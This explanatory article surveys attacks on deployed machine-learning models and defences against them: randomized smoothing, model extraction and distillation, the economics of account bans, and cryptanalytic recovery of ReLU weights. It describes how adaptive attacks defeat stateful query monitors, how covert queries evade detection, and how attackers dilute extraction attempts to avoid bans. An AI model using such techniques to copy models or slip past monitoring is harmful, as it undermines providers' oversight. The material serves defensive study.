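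Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, asks f for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The noise has standard deviation σ on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

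R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign". Then p_A = 0.9, p_B is at most 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.64. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 0.4, the noisy copies move with it, and f may label fewer of them "stop sign". The share falls most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, but even then it falls only to Φ(1.28 − 0.4/0.5), or about 68%. In this worst case, the share reaches 50% at a distance of 0.64, and beyond that the majority label can change.

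The proof holds for any f, whatever its architecture, even against an attacker who knows every parameter. More queries or a substitute model therefore can't produce a successful change within the radius. This is consistent with the claim that systems giving the same answers are equally exposed, because smoothing helps by making g's answers differ from f's.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that g labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

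| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel from black to full brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input, the same distance changes each value by less than one step.

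The certificate also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took only 0.15 seconds, but g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could look for small changes that make the vote close enough for g to abstain.

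Later work has improved these figures, but a large radius still requires heavy noise, which makes some images unrecognizable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes a method that sets the amount of noise for each image. An attacker might try to change that amount, so the method also smooths the program that sets it and certifies both stages. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, the paper reports relative gains over earlier work of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computing per prediction than ordinary smoothing. A relative gain of 17.1% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to about 47%.

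An alternative is to build the limit into the architecture, which restricts the functions the network can compute. In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the input by some distance moves the list of output scores by at most that distance. If the winning class leads the next by 1.0, an attacker must move the image by at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, to close the gap. The certificate is exact and requires no noisy copies, but older networks of this kind performed poorly when researchers made them larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a new design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.

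*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. (The radius here is the sum of the pixel changes without squaring them, so it isn't comparable with the radii above.) But the method calculates the effect of noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. A certificate for that version protects the real network only if there is a limit on how much the two differ, so these figures deserve more caution than results that follow directly from the smoothing theorem.

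A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within the radius, so the label may still be wrong. Cropping or blurring an image usually moves it much further than any radius in the table, although researchers have extended smoothing to some geometric changes such as rotation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that randomized smoothing was designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, and not for models that generate text. Someone trying to get a chatbot to break its rules can write any prompt, so a guarantee for prompts close to a given one would leave out most of what they might try.

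### Functions that queries cannot reveal

Neither differential privacy nor smoothing stops an attacker from copying the function that a model computes. The strongest theorems on preventing such copying come from cryptography, and they apply to functions that look random.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute its function quickly. Someone who lacks the key and can only send queries has at most a negligible advantage in efficiently telling the function from a random one. Cryptographers have proved that such families exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the existence of one-way functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

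An efficient attacker can't learn to predict a pseudorandom function by querying it. Suppose one could, and after some queries predicted the function's output on a new input 60% of the time. Against a table of coin tosses, the same attacker would be right only 50% of the time, because the tosses are independent. Running the attacker and counting its correct predictions would then distinguish the function from the table, but by definition no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one. Leslie Valiant made this connection between pseudorandomness and learning in 1984.

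The attacker can gather enough information to identify the key but knows no practical way to compute it. With a 128-bit key there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and each one-bit answer rules out about half of those that remain. After perhaps 150 answers, only the right key is likely to fit, but trying every key to find it would take far too long.

Neural networks can compute functions of this kind. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a result by Naor and Reingold, who used five layers of majority gates to build a function that is pseudorandom if factoring certain large numbers is hard. A majority gate is a simple artificial neuron that outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The result holds even if the attacker can choose the queries and the attacker's copy only has to do well on inputs drawn uniformly at random.

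Modern networks mostly take real numbers as inputs, so an attacker who can send 0.001 as well as 0 and 1 might find a place where the network behaves less randomly. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap with a construction that *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) had used to prove that networks are hard to learn from random examples.

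The construction adds layers that turn each real input into a bit according to its sign. A network can't switch abruptly from 0 to 1 at zero, so the conversion is unreliable near that point. Another part of the network measures how unreliable it is and subtracts a penalty, which forces the output to zero wherever the conversion fails. Sending real numbers therefore gives an attacker no advantage over sending bits, because anyone who knows the function's value for the matching string of bits can already calculate the network's answer to any real-valued query.

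Chen and colleagues used this construction to prove that, if a standard cryptographic assumption called decisional Diffie–Hellman is true, no efficient algorithm can learn every network with six hidden layers from queries, even approximately. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They proved a similar result, for some larger fixed number of layers, under another standard assumption, that the learning with errors problem is hard. The networks use ordinary rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The attacker may query any point and has to match the network only on average, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Recovering the parameters must be at least as hard, because anyone with the parameters could compute the function.

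By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that learns any network with a single hidden layer from queries. Nobody knows exactly where between one and six layers the change occurs, and finding out may require progress on an old problem about the simplest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions.

### Whether trained models are that hard to learn

The usual reply to these theorems is that a model trained on a natural task isn't a pseudorandom function. The theorems show that some networks of a given depth resist every efficient attacker, but they don't show that a spam filter is one of them.

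This reply is persuasive largely because of how developers make models. Training is an efficient algorithm that learns from examples, usually without choosing them. If no efficient algorithm can learn a function even by choosing its own queries, no developer can train a network to compute it from labelled examples. To get a pseudorandom function into a network, someone has to write its key into the parameters. A model produced by ordinary training is at least close to something learnable, so attackers can hope to relearn its task from its answers.

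But the reply doesn't prove that every trained model is easy to copy. Training shows that the task can be learned, but the model's function also includes its mistakes, which depend on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters. An attacker might match the model's accuracy and still fail to predict its errors. A method that is efficient in the theoretical sense can also require enormous resources, and no theorem establishes how many queries it takes to make a good copy of a trained network of a particular size.

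Providers can also add a pseudorandom function on purpose, but it protects only the part of the model's behaviour that is meant to be unpredictable. Suppose a bank uses one to select 1% of ordinary payments for an extra check. An attacker who copies the rest of the fraud detector still can't predict which payments the bank will select among those the attacker hasn't tested. Yet a copy that never makes these extra checks agrees with the bank's system on 99% of ordinary payments. If the bank made more of its decisions this way, the detector would be harder to copy, but those decisions would no longer depend on whether a payment looked fraudulent.

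## The case that raising the attacker's cost is enough

None of the proofs in the previous section stops an attacker from copying a model that a developer has trained on an ordinary task. Most providers respond by making attacks expensive. They accept that an attack is possible but treat the risk as tolerable if the attacker would have to spend more than the result is worth, or would lose access before getting far. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement from the company that makes Claude, describes defences meant to make these attacks "harder to execute and easier to identify".

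Banks protect cards the same way. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, and anyone can use a cash machine to check a guess. But if the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, a thief has a 0.03% chance of getting in. A thief with 3,333 stolen cards could expect to open one account, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get more cards.

### What an attack costs

Suppose an attacker needs N queries and pays c for each one. The provider bans each account after m queries on average, and a replacement costs the attacker a. The attacker needs N/m accounts, so the total cost is

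N × c + (N/m) × a = N(c + a/m).

The table uses illustrative values: a million queries at $0.02 each, and $5 for a new account.

| Queries per account before a ban (m) | Accounts needed | Cost of queries | Cost of accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 1 | $20,000 | $5 | $20,005 |
| 667 | 1,500 | $20,000 | $7,500 | $27,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 20 | 50,000 | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 |
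| 1 | 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,020,000 |

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 exchanges per account. The average number of exchanges before a ban could be higher or lower, since some accounts may have stayed active until the distillation ended.

The two parts of the cost are equal when m = a/c, which is 250 queries here. When accounts last much longer than that, banning them sooner adds little to the total. Cutting m from 5,000 to 2,500 adds only $1,000 to the attacker's bill, while cutting it from 20 to 10 adds $250,000. Bans therefore help a provider most if it can recognize an attacker within a few dozen queries.

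Identity checks raise a, the price of an account. If m is the number of queries an account lasts, only the ratio a/m matters, so making accounts ten times as expensive has the same effect as banning them ten times as fast. If an account costs $50 and lasts for 667 queries, the total is about $95,000. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the routes attackers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

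Attackers can also lower a. According to Anthropic, the distillers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts and replace each account that a provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers presumably help pay for the accounts, so a distiller may pay much less than the full price of each one. Mixing the queries also makes the accounts harder to recognize, which raises m.

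The formula leaves out rate limits because they slow the attack rather than make it more expensive. If each account is capped at r queries a day and the attacker runs k accounts at once, an attack of N queries takes N/(rk) days. At 1,000 queries a day, a million queries take 1,000 days with one account, by which time the provider will probably have replaced the model. They take ten days with 100 accounts and 72 minutes with 20,000. Like bans, rate limits work only if the attacker can't easily get more accounts.

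Whether the cost is high enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A $270,000 bill would deter most spammers trying to get past a filter, but it might not deter a company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself. Some attacks also need too few queries for the added cost to matter. The largest logistic model that Tramèr and colleagues copied took 113 queries. If the provider banned each account after 20 queries, the attacker would need six accounts and about $32.

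### Spotting an attack from its queries

To ban an account after 20 queries, a provider must be able to tell an attacker's queries from a customer's. *PRADA*, the paper on detecting extraction mentioned earlier, proposed doing this from the distribution of each client's queries. For every new query, a program measures the distance to the client's nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. When a client sends natural inputs, such as photographs, these distances tend to form a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time made many of their inputs by altering earlier ones in small, regular steps, so the distances bunched together. The program runs a standard statistical test for a bell curve and raises an alarm if the distances don't fit. Mika Juuti and colleagues, who devised the method, reported that it caught every earlier extraction attack without a false alarm.

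The test works because those attackers made up their inputs. Someone who sends only real photographs may produce the same bell curve as an honest customer. The program also examines each client separately, so an attacker with many accounts can give it only a few queries to judge per account.

Language models make the problem harder because an attacker can write prompts that look like a customer's. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which is not suspicious by itself. The company recognized the attack because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

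Evasion attacks should be easier to spot because the attacker usually has to send many slightly different versions of one image, which few customers have reason to do. Several defences store earlier queries and react when a new one is too similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) compared four such defences.

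| Defence | What it compares | Whose earlier queries | Response to a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stateful detection | Features computed by a neural network | Same account | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | Fingerprints made from the pixels | All users | Refuses the query |
| PIHA | Fingerprints made from colour and texture | All users | Refuses the query |
| IIoT-SDA (for malware) | Features computed by a neural network | Same account | Refuses the query |

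Blacklight, published in 2022, rounds an image's pixel values to remove faint noise. It then turns each of many segments of the image into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anything in the segment changes. Fifty of these hashes make up the image's fingerprint. If an attacker alters an image slightly, most segments stay the same after rounding, so the two fingerprints share many hashes, while those of unrelated images share almost none.

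Blacklight compares each query with those of every user, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It clears its records about once a day, so an attacker could send a few queries, wait for the next reset and send a few more. Its developers calculated that the fastest attack would then take about three years. None of the attacks they tested succeeded while the defence was running. Some attackers tried to disguise their queries by rotating, shifting or otherwise distorting each image, but a distortion large enough to escape detection also spoiled the information they needed from the answer.

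Feng and colleagues then adapted six known evasion attacks to get around such defences. The success rate for the best of these rose from close to 0% to almost 100% against each of the four defences, on several data sets and with a practical number of queries. The attacker didn't need to know which defence the provider was using, or whether it was using one at all. The success rate also stayed high against several modified versions of the defences.

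The attacks worked because each refusal or acceptance shows the attacker whether a query was too close to an earlier one. The attacker can therefore learn about the detector as well as the model behind it. The detector is in effect a second classifier that returns only a label, and it is open to the same kind of attack as the first.

A provider could reveal less by delaying bans, for example by issuing them in weekly batches, so that attackers can't easily tell which queries triggered a ban. But the accounts then stay open longer, which raises m and makes the attack cheaper. A quick ban limits what the attacker collects from an account but shows more clearly what triggered it. Feng and colleagues' experiments don't establish the best balance between the two, and they concern evasion of classifiers. An attacker who is distilling a language model doesn't need near-copies of one input, so a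 defence like Blacklight would have little to detect.

### Attacks that look like ordinary use

Cryptographers have shown that, in some settings, no practical detector can find anything suspicious in an attacker's queries. Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer introduced the idea in *Covert Learning* (2021). They had in mind scientists who pay an outside laboratory to run experiments, for example in drug design, and don't want it to find out what they are looking for. The laboratory sees every experiment they choose and its result. The aim is for the scientists to learn what they want without an observer working out what they were looking for or what they found.

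An attacker can hide the purpose of a query. Suppose a model takes four yes-or-no features, written as a string of four bits, and outputs 1 if exactly one of features 1 and 3 is present, and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants to know whether feature 1 matters. Sending 0000 and then 1000 would tell them, but those queries look like a test. The attacker instead picks a random string, 0110, sends it, and then sends it again with the first bit changed, as 1110. The model returns 1 and then 0. Each query alone is a random string, but because the answers differ, the attacker learns that feature 1 matters.

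A detector that compares the two queries will still find that they differ in a single bit. Canetti and Karchmer therefore spread the hidden relation across a large set of queries and add random errors to it. The attacker, who created the relation, can use it to decode the answers, but the set looks like random strings to anyone else.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, a solver tries to find a secret string of bits from many random strings, each with an extra bit indicating whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s in the places where the secret has 1s. Ordinary algebra recovers the secret quickly if every extra bit is correct, but nobody knows an efficient method when a fixed fraction of them, say 10%, are wrong. An efficient detector that could reliably recognize the covert queries would provide such a method.

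Karchmer applied this to defences that only observe queries. He called such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches anyone who would otherwise reconstruct the model. A defence with both properties would force attackers to behave like honest clients whose queries are random examples. This would be valuable because some models, such as decision trees of moderate size, are easy to learn from chosen queries, but no one knows how to learn them efficiently from random examples alone.

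A covert attacker gets the benefit of choosing its queries while making them look random. Karchmer proved that, for models that a moderate-sized decision tree can compute, no efficient defence that watches only the queries can be both complete and sound. The proof relies on a strong form of the noisy-parity assumption, which holds that even algorithms much slower than those usually called efficient can't solve the problem. The attack doesn't have to adapt to the defence, so it works even if the provider never reveals which queries look suspicious.

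The theorem's conditions limit what it implies for real services. In the main construction, an honest client's queries are random strings of bits, but an attacker who sent random pixels to a service for classifying holiday photographs would stand out at once. Karchmer extended the method to cases where some features are more common than others, but only if the features vary independently and the model depends on very few of them. Nobody has proved a similar result for large neural networks that read ordinary photographs or text.

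A covert attacker also has to pay for every query, so prices, identity checks and caps on use still raise the cost. And the theorem doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, which even a perfectly disguised prompt can't hide. Anthropic traced the three distillation campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same attackers. The accounts it linked to one developer, DeepSeek, shared payment methods and sent their queries at coordinated times.

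### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new measures have cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces, which the company calls the most valuable kind of data for distillation, as quoted in the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before.

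Some of the measures restrict where a trace, the record of Claude's reasoning, can go. A developer's software normally sends the earlier parts of a conversation back to Claude with each new message, including the trace, which the model can use in its next answer. An attacker might put the trace in a different context and try to get a model to reveal its contents. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, describes the restrictions. API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Older models with weaker protections can't read traces from newer ones, and only the organization that made the original request can use a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the ban on editing covers every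 API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for direct or indirect requests to reveal the full reasoning. Anthropic says that internal and external teams tested the filters and that it then fixed the weaknesses they found. It reports that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and compares the system's robustness to that of the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

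The remaining measures target accounts. Anthropic looks for similar wording, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across many accounts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. It also limits persistent offenders' usage and, since 24 September, has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

Charging for blocked requests raises the attacker's costs considerably. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts and the attacker wants a million reasoning traces, which will take ten million attempts. At $0.02 each, the million successful attempts cost $20,000. If the provider also charges $0.02 for each blocked attempt, the total rises to $200,000, excluding the cost of any accounts. The actual increase is probably smaller, because Claude doesn't write an answer to a blocked request, but the attacker can no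 longer probe the filter for free.

Some of these defenses also burden honest customers. The filters block a few legitimate requests, and the customer may be charged for them. Some developers had legitimate reasons to change earlier parts of a conversation and had to rewrite the software that did it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation (titled *Preserved thinking*, like the help page), the interface rejects an altered conversation by default. Developers can instead choose to have the affected reasoning removed, in which case the request succeeds and they aren't charged for the removed part. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so it lost revenue too.

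If distillers kept spending the same amount and received 10 to 100 times less reasoning, each trace became 10 to 100 times as expensive. In the example with 667 queries per account, the cost of a million traces would rise from $27,500 to between $275,000 and $2.75 million. But distillers may have spent less on Claude after the changes or moved to another provider, in which case the fall would be weaker evidence about the price of an attack. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic counted only the reasoning extracted on its own platform. A company also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so a campaign that went undetected both before and after the changes wouldn't affect the figure.

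Anthropic measured these results itself, and no outside auditor has confirmed them. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the company acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system and doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new methods. These admissions should be taken seriously because the defences that Feng and colleagues broke had also done very well until someone designed an attack against them. Customers also still receive Claude's final answers, which an attacker can use for distillation even if they are less useful than the reasoning.

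OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, gives a similar account. It describes an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their methods while trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the rate for reasoning produced in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

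OpenAI ran this test itself. It is hard to tell from the average success rate how many attempts an attacker would need. If every attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per trace, up from about two. But the average would also be 0.2% if one method in 500 always worked and the rest never did. An attacker who found that method could get a trace on every attempt until OpenAI noticed.

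OpenAI's enforcement figures suggest that bans alone don't make attackers give up. The company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, yet it says the pace of distillation increased significantly over the summer. It also shares signs of an attack with other providers, which should make it harder for a distiller banned from one service to continue on another.

### False alarms

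Because most requests come from honest customers, a filter with a false-positive rate of just 0.1% can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary requests. Ten million requests then include 1,000 attacks, of which the filter catches 900. It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 ordinary requests, so only 900 of the 10,899 alarms are real, or about 8%.

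The share depends heavily on how common attacks are.

| Attacks among all requests | Attacks caught per 10 million requests | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

Distillers send so many queries that attacks could make up well over 1 in 10,000 queries on a popular service, at least during a campaign. That share would fall if the defences worked. A filter that drove most attackers away would at first catch more attacks than it raised false alarms, but later nearly all of its alarms would come from honest customers.

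Banning a customer by mistake is much more serious than blocking a single request by mistake. If a provider banned accounts after one alarm, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of losing the account. Waiting for several alarms is safer. If a ban requires three alarms in 20 requests, an honest customer has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it in any given set of 20. An attacker who sends only extraction requests will usually trigger it within four or five requests.

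This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is often wrong. Someone who studies how language models reason may send many legitimate requests that resemble extraction, so one false alarm makes another more likely. The provider needs a way for such customers to prove who they are, which brings back the cost and inconvenience of identity checks.

An attacker can also mix extraction attempts with ordinary requests. If only one request in 100 is an attempt, an account will rarely produce three alarms in 20 requests. The filter still blocks most of the attempts, but the account stays open much longer. If the attacker has to pay for the 99 ordinary requests at $0.02 each, the cost of an attempt rises from $0.02 to $2. In a proxy network, unrelated customers send and pay for those requests.

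## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

An attacker can recover a logistic classifier by inverting its scores and solving linear equations. Neural networks are harder to recover because they apply a nonlinear function at every layer. But in one very common kind of network, this function is so simple that an attacker can sometimes still work out the weights, apart from differences that don't affect the answers.

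### Kinks in a ReLU network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

As long as no neuron's total changes sign, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. When a neuron's total passes through zero, the neuron switches on or off and the rate changes abruptly. The output is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph along the line consists of straight segments joined at kinks.

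In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these kinks to recover weights. They compared the task to breaking a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that resist this kind of attack, whereas developers design neural networks to be accurate.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how the attack works. Suppose it computes

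f(a, b) = 2 × ReLU(3a − b − 1) + ReLU(a + b + 2).

The attacker keeps b at 0 and varies a. Near a = 0 the output is a + 2, with slope 1, and near a = 1 it is 7a, with slope 7. The slopes differ, so there is a kink in between. If there is only one, it lies where the two lines meet, at a = 1/3. The attacker can check this with one more query at that point, which should return 7/3. A different value would mean that the interval contains other kinks, and the attacker would then search a shorter interval.

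The attacker then measures the slope on both sides of the kink at (1/3, 0) in three directions.

| Direction of movement | Slope before the kink | Slope after the kink | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a increases | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| b increases | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| a and b increase together | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The second neuron is on throughout, so it adds the same amount to the slope on both sides of the kink, and the change in slope comes from the first neuron. Ignoring signs, the first neuron's weights on a and b must be in the ratio 3 to 1. If they had the same sign, the change in the last row would be 6 + 2 = 8, but it is 4, so the signs are opposite. The neuron's total must also be zero at the kink, so if its weights are 3 and −1, its bias is −1.

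These three numbers are correct only up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because doubling all three numbers and halving the neuron's output weight leaves every answer unchanged, but its sign does, since a neuron with the values −3, 1 and 1 is on where the real one is off. The change of slope is the same for either sign, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ by z, which has no kink.

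An attacker who has also located the second neuron can find the sign by raising a and lowering b by equal amounts, which leaves the second neuron's total unchanged. Starting at the kink, this change raises the output by 8 per unit, while the opposite change leaves the output the same. The first neuron is therefore on when a is higher, which matches its weights of 3 and −1.

Once attackers know the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. But they can't choose the inputs to the second layer freely, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. At any given kink, about half of the previous layer's neurons output zero, so attackers can't measure the weights attached to them there. They have to combine partial results from several kinks of the same neuron. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, an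 error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so the researchers had to develop a way to refine each layer before moving to the next.

### How deep exact recovery has gone

The largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered classified handwritten digits and had about 100,000 parameters, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004 on any input. The deepest network they recovered had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

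They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input and received the raw output, calculated with 64-bit precision. They wrote that adding noise or returning only the label would easily defeat the attack. In most deep networks, they had to find the neurons' signs by trying every combination in a layer, so each extra neuron doubled the work.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to try every combination of signs. Starting at a kink, the attacker moves the input slightly in a direction that changes the target neuron's total much more than the other neurons' totals. If the neuron is on, the change reaches the output, and if it is off, the ReLU blocks it. Other neurons can obscure the effect, so the attacker compares the two sides at 200 kinks and takes a vote.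 The researchers tested this on an image classifier with 1.25 million parameters in eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. They estimated that a 256-core computer would find all the signs in 32 minutes, whereas the older method would have to search 2²⁵⁶ combinations in each layer.

Those 32 minutes cover only part of the attack. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment took the sizes of the weights as given, and that the existing method for finding them failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer. According to the paper, the method failed because the equations for a deep layer often don't contain enough independent information, and because the attacker can mistake a kink from a later layer for one from the layer under attack.

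After fixing these problems, Liu and colleagues recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone, but each layer had only eight neurons. The attack took under two hours and about 300 million queries for a digit classifier, and over 19 hours and about 930 million queries for a classifier of small colour photographs. Even at a hundredth of a cent per query, the second attack would cost about $93,000 for a network with about 25,000 parameters. When they doubled the digit classifier's width to 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

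The eight-neuron copies were also incomplete. The attack on the digit classifier recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output, but the missing ones affected about a quarter of the inputs tested. One missing weight alone affected 11%. It connected two neurons, and the second neuron's kinks all occurred where the first was off, so no kink revealed the weight and more queries wouldn't have helped. The test inputs were random points in a very large range, so the share of real images affected could be quite different.

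### Recovery from labels

If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't measure the output's slope but can still find where the label changes. The boundary between two labels is also made of flat pieces. Suppose the toy network returns 1 when f is above 4 and 0 otherwise. Two pieces of its boundary lie on the lines b = 2 − a and b = 7a − 4 and meet at (0.75, 1.25), where the first neuron's total, 3a − b − 1, is exactly zero. An attacker who follows the boundary until it changes direction has found a kink without seeing a score. In a larger network, corners caused by the same first-layer neuron all lie on one flat surface, and enough of them determine that neuron's weights.

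An early attack of this kind, described in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), worked on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. But Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues write in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) that these networks had at most four hidden neurons, so nearly all their parameters were weights on the inputs.

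Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers. Finding the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours more. These times exclude some of the work a real attacker would have to do. The researchers calculated slopes directly from the network instead of estimating them from labels, and assumed they had recovered every earlier layer perfectly. The times also exclude sorting the corners by neuron, which would take weeks with a simple method. The experiment shows that the parts of the attack work, but the researchers did not run the whole attack from labels to a copied network.

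The claim that this method is efficient also depends on every neuron switching on and off often enough to be found. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested trained networks and found neurons that stayed on through many queries. In deeper networks, some needed exponentially more queries before they switched. When scores are available, such a neuron barely hinders the attack, because it acts as a linear function that the attacker can merge into the next layer. When only labels are available, a single such neuron can stop the attack from progressing.

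Ito and colleagues proposed inferring the missing weights from kinks in the next layer. The resulting copy may have different parameters, but it gives the same answers as long as those neurons don't switch.

### Smooth functions and lower precision

The two image classifiers with around a million parameters were large for this research, but they labelled only about 52% of test images correctly, while a leading model reached 99.5%. Better image models generally use more complex architectures, and many calculate with lower numerical precision.

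The attacker needs precise outputs because measuring slopes means subtracting nearly equal numbers. Moving a by 0.001 in the toy network changes the output by 0.001 on one side of the kink and 0.007 on the other. If the service rounded its outputs to two decimals, the attacker would often see no change on either side. Larger steps would help here, but in a network with thousands of neurons they would cross other kinks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of recovering weights from a device's power consumption, notes that efficient query attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks. These attacks therefore don't work on the larger 16-bit image networks in the study.

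A small change to the activation function can greatly affect how many neurons an attacker recovers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. They gave the attacker help that no customer would have, including access to the network's internal values and parameters. Even with this help, the attack recovered no ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, but it recovered between 51 and 57 with Leaky ReLU. An inactive Leaky ReLU neuron still passes on a weak signal, which probably explains much of the difference.

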